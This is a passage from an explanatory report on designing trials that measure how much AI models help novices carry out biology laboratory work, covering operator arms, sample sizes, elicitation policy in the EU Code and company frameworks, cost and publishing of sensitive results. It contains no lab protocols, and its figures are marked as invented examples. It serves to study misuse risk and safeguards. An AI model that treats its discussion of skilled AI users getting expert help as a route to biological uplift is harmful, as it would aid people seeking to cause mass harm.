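Most of OpenAI's biology tests substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones, and all of them end with a written answer. The gpt-oss models cannot process images, so a user could not show them a photograph of a failed experiment. Guerra calls her team's tests "snapshots" because testing the whole path to an attack is difficult.

AISI's tests have come closer to laboratory work than most. AISI scored AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that an essential component was missing, and checked selected protocols in a laboratory. By late 2024, models could write feasible protocols. AISI also found that novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices who used the internet alone. The written part of the task has therefore become much easier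 for novices, but few novices in the wet-lab trial produced even a harmless virus, with or without AI.

An elicited score also lacks a comparison group. Suppose skilled testers get a model to answer 90% of a project's questions correctly, and an attacker could answer 60% from books and papers. The attacker can turn a correct answer into a working experiment 20% of the time. If the attacker uses the model as well as the testers did, the chance of success rises from 12% (0.6 × 0.2) to 18% (0.9 × 0.2), so the available uplift is 6 percentage points. An attacker with the same laboratory skill who could answer only 10% without AI would gain 16 points from the same model.

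## How to pair a trial with maximal elicitation

A trial's result depends on how well the participants use AI, and a score from maximal elicitation has no comparison group. Researchers could make up for both weaknesses by running the trial and the elicitation on the same tasks, with the same model versions. Hong and colleagues think that written tests may overstate what novices gain and that their own trial may understate it. They call separating the two effects "a key challenge for future evaluation design".

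### The arms and what each comparison isolates

A combined trial would add several arms to the usual two. In two of the new arms, each novice works with an operator who helps with information but never touches the laboratory equipment. The AI operator is highly skilled with AI models and has no training in biology, while the search-only operator is equally able but may use only the web.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | Who has run or proposed it |
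|---|---|---|
| Novices using AI freely, against novices with internet only | Realized uplift for ordinary novices | Run at Los Alamos and by Hong and colleagues |
| Novices with long AI training, against novices using AI freely | What AI skill adds, if a course can teach it | Hong and colleagues suggest more training in future studies |
| Novices with an AI operator, against novices with a search-only operator | Uplift for a small team that includes a skilled AI user | Illustrative construction |
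| Novices with a search-only operator, against novices with internet only | What a second able person adds without AI | Illustrative construction |
| Specialists with AI, against specialists without it | Uplift for trained scientists | Run on written tasks; Righetti of METR wants pilots of harder studies |
| Model alone, against novices using AI freely (written parts only) | Ability that novices leave unused on paper | Run on written tests by Zhang and colleagues |

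A single trial with all of these arms is also a hypothetical example. Two earlier exercises come close to the operator arms, but every team in Anthropic's crop exercise had AI, and the helpers at Los Alamos were subject experts who assisted both arms.

Everyone in the wet-lab trial took the short AI course, so it could not favor one arm. If only the training arm spent 40 hours learning to use AI, its members would also practice breaking a problem into parts, which helps with a search engine too. To offset this, the internet-only arm could take a course of equal length on finding and judging web sources.

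A trial with both the training and operator arms is more informative than a trial with only one. If trained novices do no better than untrained ones but AI operators make a large difference, then AI skill matters and the course failed to teach it. If neither makes a difference, the models or the manual work probably limit what people can do.

### Why an AI operator needs a counterpart without AI

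Comparing novices who have an AI operator with novices who have only the internet would overstate the effect of the AI, because some of the help would come from the operator even without it. The operator is a second intelligent adult who reads the instructions, spots contradictions and remembers what went wrong last week.

The table gives two invented sets of results. They differ only in how much a search-only operator helps.

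| Arm | A second person adds nothing | A second person helps a good deal |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 6% | 6% |
| Novices with a search-only operator | 6% | 15% |
| Novices using AI freely | 8% | 8% |
| Novices with an AI operator | 22% | 22% |
| **Uplift for the team with the operator** | **16 points** | **7 points** |

Realized uplift is 2 points in both columns (8% minus 6%). A trial without the search-only arm would show a 16-point gain in both columns, but 9 of those points in the right-hand column come from having a partner.

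To get equally able operators, researchers could recruit a single pool of people who are good with AI and know no biology, then randomly assign which of them may use AI during the trial. This fits the definition of available uplift. If the attacker is a team that includes a software engineer, $q_0(a)$ is what that team could do with the engineer searching the web, and an undergraduate working alone is a poor proxy for that. However, people who use AI all day may be out of practice with search engines, or may resent being refused their usual tools. Some practice beforehand would help with the first problem, and extra pay for good results might help with the second, provided both groups can earn it.

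Both kinds of operator would have to follow the same rules. They could sit in another room, exchange text and photographs with the novice, and work the same hours. The novice in the AI team should have AI access too, since a real team would probably allow it. Neither member of the search-only team should have AI access.

Keeping the search-only operators from using AI may be difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, but operators who work with AI for a living would be more tempted to use it.

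The people judging the results should not know which participants had AI. In the wet-lab trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone tested them. An operator trial could do the same.

In a simpler design, researchers could recruit software engineers without laboratory experience and give half of them AI. An engineer working alone resembles a lone attacker more closely than a pair does, and the trial would need no operators. But few people with well-paid AI skills will spend eight weeks at a bench, while an operator can work from an office and help several novices.

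### How many people the trial needs

The sample-size formula for two proportions gives these numbers for the example in which a second person adds nothing, with 80% power and a 5% two-sided test.

| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI operator against search-only operator | 22% and 6% | About 70 |
| AI operator against free AI use | 22% and 8% | About 98 |
| Free AI use against internet only | 8% and 6% | About 2,550 |

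A trial with two operator arms would need 140 novices, 70 per arm, which is fewer than the 153 in the wet-lab trial. It could detect a large gain for a team with a skilled AI user. Detecting the 2-point gain for ordinary novices would require about 5,100 people.

The comparison between AI operators and free AI use answers a different question. It shows what a novice gains by adding a skilled partner, and the gain includes the partner's general ability. To show that AI adds more for the team than for the ordinary novice, researchers have to compare the two uplifts:

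$$(22\% - 6\%) - (8\% - 6\%) = 14 \text{ points}$$

This uses all four arms, and the chance variation in each of them adds to the uncertainty. The number needed is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1716 + 0.0564 + 0.0736 + 0.0564)}{0.14^2} \approx 143$$

per arm, or 573 people in total. The figures in the brackets are $p(1-p)$ for the four success rates.

If a search-only operator raises success to 15%, detecting the remaining 7 points of uplift takes about 480 people per arm. Researchers can't know in advance how much a second person will help, so they should pilot the search-only arm before setting the size of the trial. Hong and colleagues also recommend larger pilots.

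Operators who each help several novices add another complication. Novices who share a good operator will tend to succeed together, so each of them tells the researchers less than an independent participant would. The usual correction multiplies the number of novices by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of novices per operator and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. With seven novices per operator and $\rho$ at 0.1, the factor is 1.6, so each arm needs 112 novices instead of 70, along with 16 operators. An operator also learns some biology from every novice and may no longer count as untrained by the end. Both kinds of operator should therefore help the same number of novices, over the same weeks.

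Specialists are harder to fit into this design because of their high baseline. Detecting a rise from 60% to 63% would take about 4,100 people per arm. A small specialist arm would be more useful for measuring how long the work took and how many serious errors remained.

### Adding the model-alone score

Some parts of a laboratory task can be done on paper, such as choosing DNA fragments and a method for joining them. The elicitation team can have the model do only these parts, while participants go on to do the lab work as well. For a fair comparison, each participant has to submit a written plan before starting the lab work, and graders have to mark all the plans by the same criteria without knowing who or what wrote them.

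Each plan should also commit to one choice, to avoid the overcounting of correct DNA fragments that occurred in the wet-lab trial.

The elicitation team should report one score for a plain prompt and another for its best effort with tools and repeated attempts. If developers release new models during the trial, the participants and the team should switch on the same day, or neither should. The team can repeat its part six months later with the techniques people have discovered since. This costs little because it needs no laboratory, and it shows how quickly the trial's written results are going out of date.

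If a participant's plan fails, the researchers can record the failure, then give the participant a correct plan and let them continue. This is in line with Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice on splitting tasks. The researchers can then measure how often people finish when they have a correct plan. The table extends the invented example.

| | Has a workable plan | Completes the bench work with such a plan | Completes the whole task |
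|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Novices with a search-only operator | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Novices using AI freely | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Novices with an AI operator | 88% | 25% | 22% |
| Model alone, best effort | 95% | – | – |

The 95% is a share of plans and the 8% is a share of people who finished an experiment, so the 87-point difference doesn't measure how much of the model's ability novices left unused. Even a person with a perfect plan usually fails at the bench in this example, so no amount of skill with the AI could recover all 87 points.

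The trial and the maximal elicitation have to be compared on the same measure. On written plans, the model alone scores 55 points higher than novices using AI freely and 7 points higher than novices with an AI operator. If the team with the operator had plans as good as the model's best and still completed the bench work 25% of the time, its overall success rate would be 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24%. Better planning could therefore add only about 2 points to its current 22%. Any larger gain would have to come from better help during the manual work, which scores on written plans don't measure.

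### Reporting a result for each attacker

A combined trial produces several uplift figures, each for a particular kind of attacker. The results below are invented, with 98 people per arm and no correction for shared operators.

| Attacker | Comparison | Uplift in the laboratory (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained person who uses AI as ordinary recruits do | Free AI use against internet only | 2 points (−5 to 9) |
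| Untrained team with one very skilled AI user | AI operator against search-only operator | 16 points (7 to 25) |
| Trained biologist | Specialists with and without AI | Report time saved and errors avoided |
| Well-funded laboratory that can retrain the model | None in the trial | No estimate; written score only |

A summary could describe uplift as ranging from about 2 points for ordinary novices to about 16 for a team with a skilled AI user. The two figures are for different people, and each has its own uncertainty interval, so the range between them is not a margin of error.

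A real team could gain more than these 16 points, because it might have a better operator, work for longer than eight weeks or use a model with further training. But it would also have to find its own materials and keep its work secret, which could lower its chance of success. Researchers should publish the success rates as well as the differences between them, and show how much results varied between operators, since an average can hide a few very effective ones.

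It also helps to decide beforehand what each result would mean. Righetti, writing for METR, recommends registering predictions before a trial, as his team did, and asks developers to think about which results should lead to stronger safeguards. A company might commit to acting on the operator comparison if the lower end of its interval is above 5 points. In the example, the lower end is above 5 points, so the company would act. It could not have decided whether to act from the figures for ordinary novices alone.

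### What rules and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring elicitation that fits a specified attacker. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign it must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Its examples of elicitation include tools, scaffolding, further training and more computing time per question. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), expects signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

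Companies don't have to sign the Code of Practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The elicitation requirement concerns how developers test the model, and meeting it does not in itself require a trial with human participants. But a developer that has to match misusers' abilities must first decide who the misusers are, and an operator arm would show whether it had judged their AI skill correctly.

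Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) originally specified a testing method that included using 1% of a model's computing budget for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because fixed methods go out of date. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, sets no standard for elicitation in its main text and doesn't require a human trial. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, "for example, via capability evaluations", but says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

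A commitment to test does not guarantee good elicitation. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still carries a note from October 2024 in which the company admits that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

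In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to "measure the full extent of model capabilities" and describes quick tests for every release, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

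The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, consultations and expensive outside evaluations. A human trial could be one of these, but the passages on risk assessment do not require one.

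OpenAI's lower bound applies to the model's capability, so an attacker may still achieve less with the model than its score indicates. In the invented example, later techniques might raise the model's score on written plans above 95%, but novices using AI freely would still complete the task only 8% of the time unless they got better at using it.

Both companies name the attackers they have in mind, by training and resources.

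| Company and threshold | Assumed attacker | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat | Not stated for the expert |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Person or group with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Team with, for instance, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

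None of these descriptions mentions AI skill. A software engineer with a science degree who builds AI tools for a living meets the description for CB-1, and so does a classmate who rarely uses chatbots. A trial of ordinary recruits mainly tests people like the classmate. Either company could address AI skill in its definitions so that testers would know whether they needed an operator arm.

The last column affects the choice of comparison arms. An internet-only arm that uses today's web does not exactly answer either company's question, because it has more than the tools of 2021 but lacks the AI models of 2023. For CB-2, the natural comparison is between specialists with a current model and specialists with a 2023 model. This would probably show less uplift than a comparison against specialists with no AI, because the older model would also help.

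Government guidance outside the EU is looser. AISI suggests that testers relate elicitation to particular kinds of attacker, but developers do not have to do so. The 2023 US order on testing AI for help with weapons is no longer in force. Google DeepMind's aim of matching a motivated bad actor's effort, which resembles Anthropic's old wording, comes from a research paper.

### Cost and delay

Righetti's account for METR compares the wet-lab trial's cost of $1.9 million with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A written test can be rerun on every new model, but he notes that models seem to beat most such tests within months, so the costs per useful year are closer than they look.

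Most of the trial's costs were fixed, which favors adding arms to a trial over running a separate one. Suppose 60% of the $1.9 million was fixed and the rest came to about $5,000 per participant. Four arms of 98 people would then cost about $3.1 million, plus the operators' pay. The 60% is invented, and the total would be higher if the trial needed more laboratory space.

Righetti considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who can organize such a study. A team of four worked on the wet-lab trial for more than a year. He proposes permanent teams, either funded jointly by AI companies or run by government AI safety institutes. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 each if five companies split the cost equally. Pooled funding also makes it harder for one company to drop a trial whose results it dislikes, though the funders as a group would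 still have an interest in reassuring results. Two funders of the wet-lab trial each had a representative on its advisory board. These representatives were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

Delay is the more serious objection. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes running trials twice a year, separately from releases, and making them more frequent over time. He suggests that if policymakers ever needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, so twice-yearly trials could inform those reports without delaying any release.

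Between trials, a company could update the written part alone. Suppose the next model lets novices who use AI freely write workable plans 80% of the time instead of 40%. If those with workable plans still completed the bench work 20% of the time, the overall success rate would rise from 8% to 16%. The next trial would have to check this projection, because a better model may also help with the bench work.

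Righetti acknowledges that the twice-yearly schedule fails when a release can't be reversed or when too much could go wrong before the next trial. A developer of open-weight models would have to finish the trial before release, or rely on maximal elicitation and accept that the result may overstate the danger.

Righetti also distinguishes between when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably. Building them takes months, so he wants them ready before any trial shows that they are needed. Developers could start building when a model gets a high elicited score, since that score is available early and overestimates what most attackers could gain. The trial's results could then help them decide how strict the safeguards need to be.

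### Sensitive findings

An operator trial could produce more dangerous records than an ordinary one. If AI operators did well, their transcripts would show how someone without biology training can get expert help from a model, and other people could copy the method. Operators would also leave the trial knowing the method.

The researchers can reduce the danger by using harmless stand-ins for the tasks, as the wet-lab trial did, and by publishing success rates without the transcripts. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized the paper.

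Outsiders can't check a result when its details are secret. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports show one way to address this. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company discloses that it has removed something from the public version, aims to explain briefly why, and shares the complete report with at least 200 employees. When outside experts review a report, they see nearly everything and publish their opinion of it. The policy requires such a review only in limited cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The funders of an uplift trial could require one every time.

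### Does this always mean designing for the worst case?

An operator arm could bias a trial toward finding uplift. Researchers could keep finding better operators, adding tools or allowing more time until the trial showed some uplift, and then every model would look dangerous. The search-only arm prevents part of this, since extra time and talent go to both teams. Specifying the attacker beforehand prevents most of the rest. If the trial is meant to represent a lone engineer with a laptop and a few thousand dollars, researchers should not later give the operator a research group and a specially trained model.

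The most capable attackers may also not account for most of the danger. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers use AI as ordinary recruits do and 50 have help from a skilled operator. With the invented figures, AI would let about 20 more of the first group complete the laboratory task (1,000 × 0.02) and 8 more of the second (50 × 0.16). A company that looked only at the 16-point gain would concentrate on the smaller problem, though it would miss more than a quarter of the roughly 28 extra successes if it ignored the second group.

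How much the worst case should count depends on the decision. If a company offers a model only through its own service, it can watch for skilled misuse and respond, so the result for ordinary users matters a good deal. Once a model's weights are public, skilled users can share what they build with everyone else, so the skilled operator's result is the better guide to what novices may eventually be able to do.
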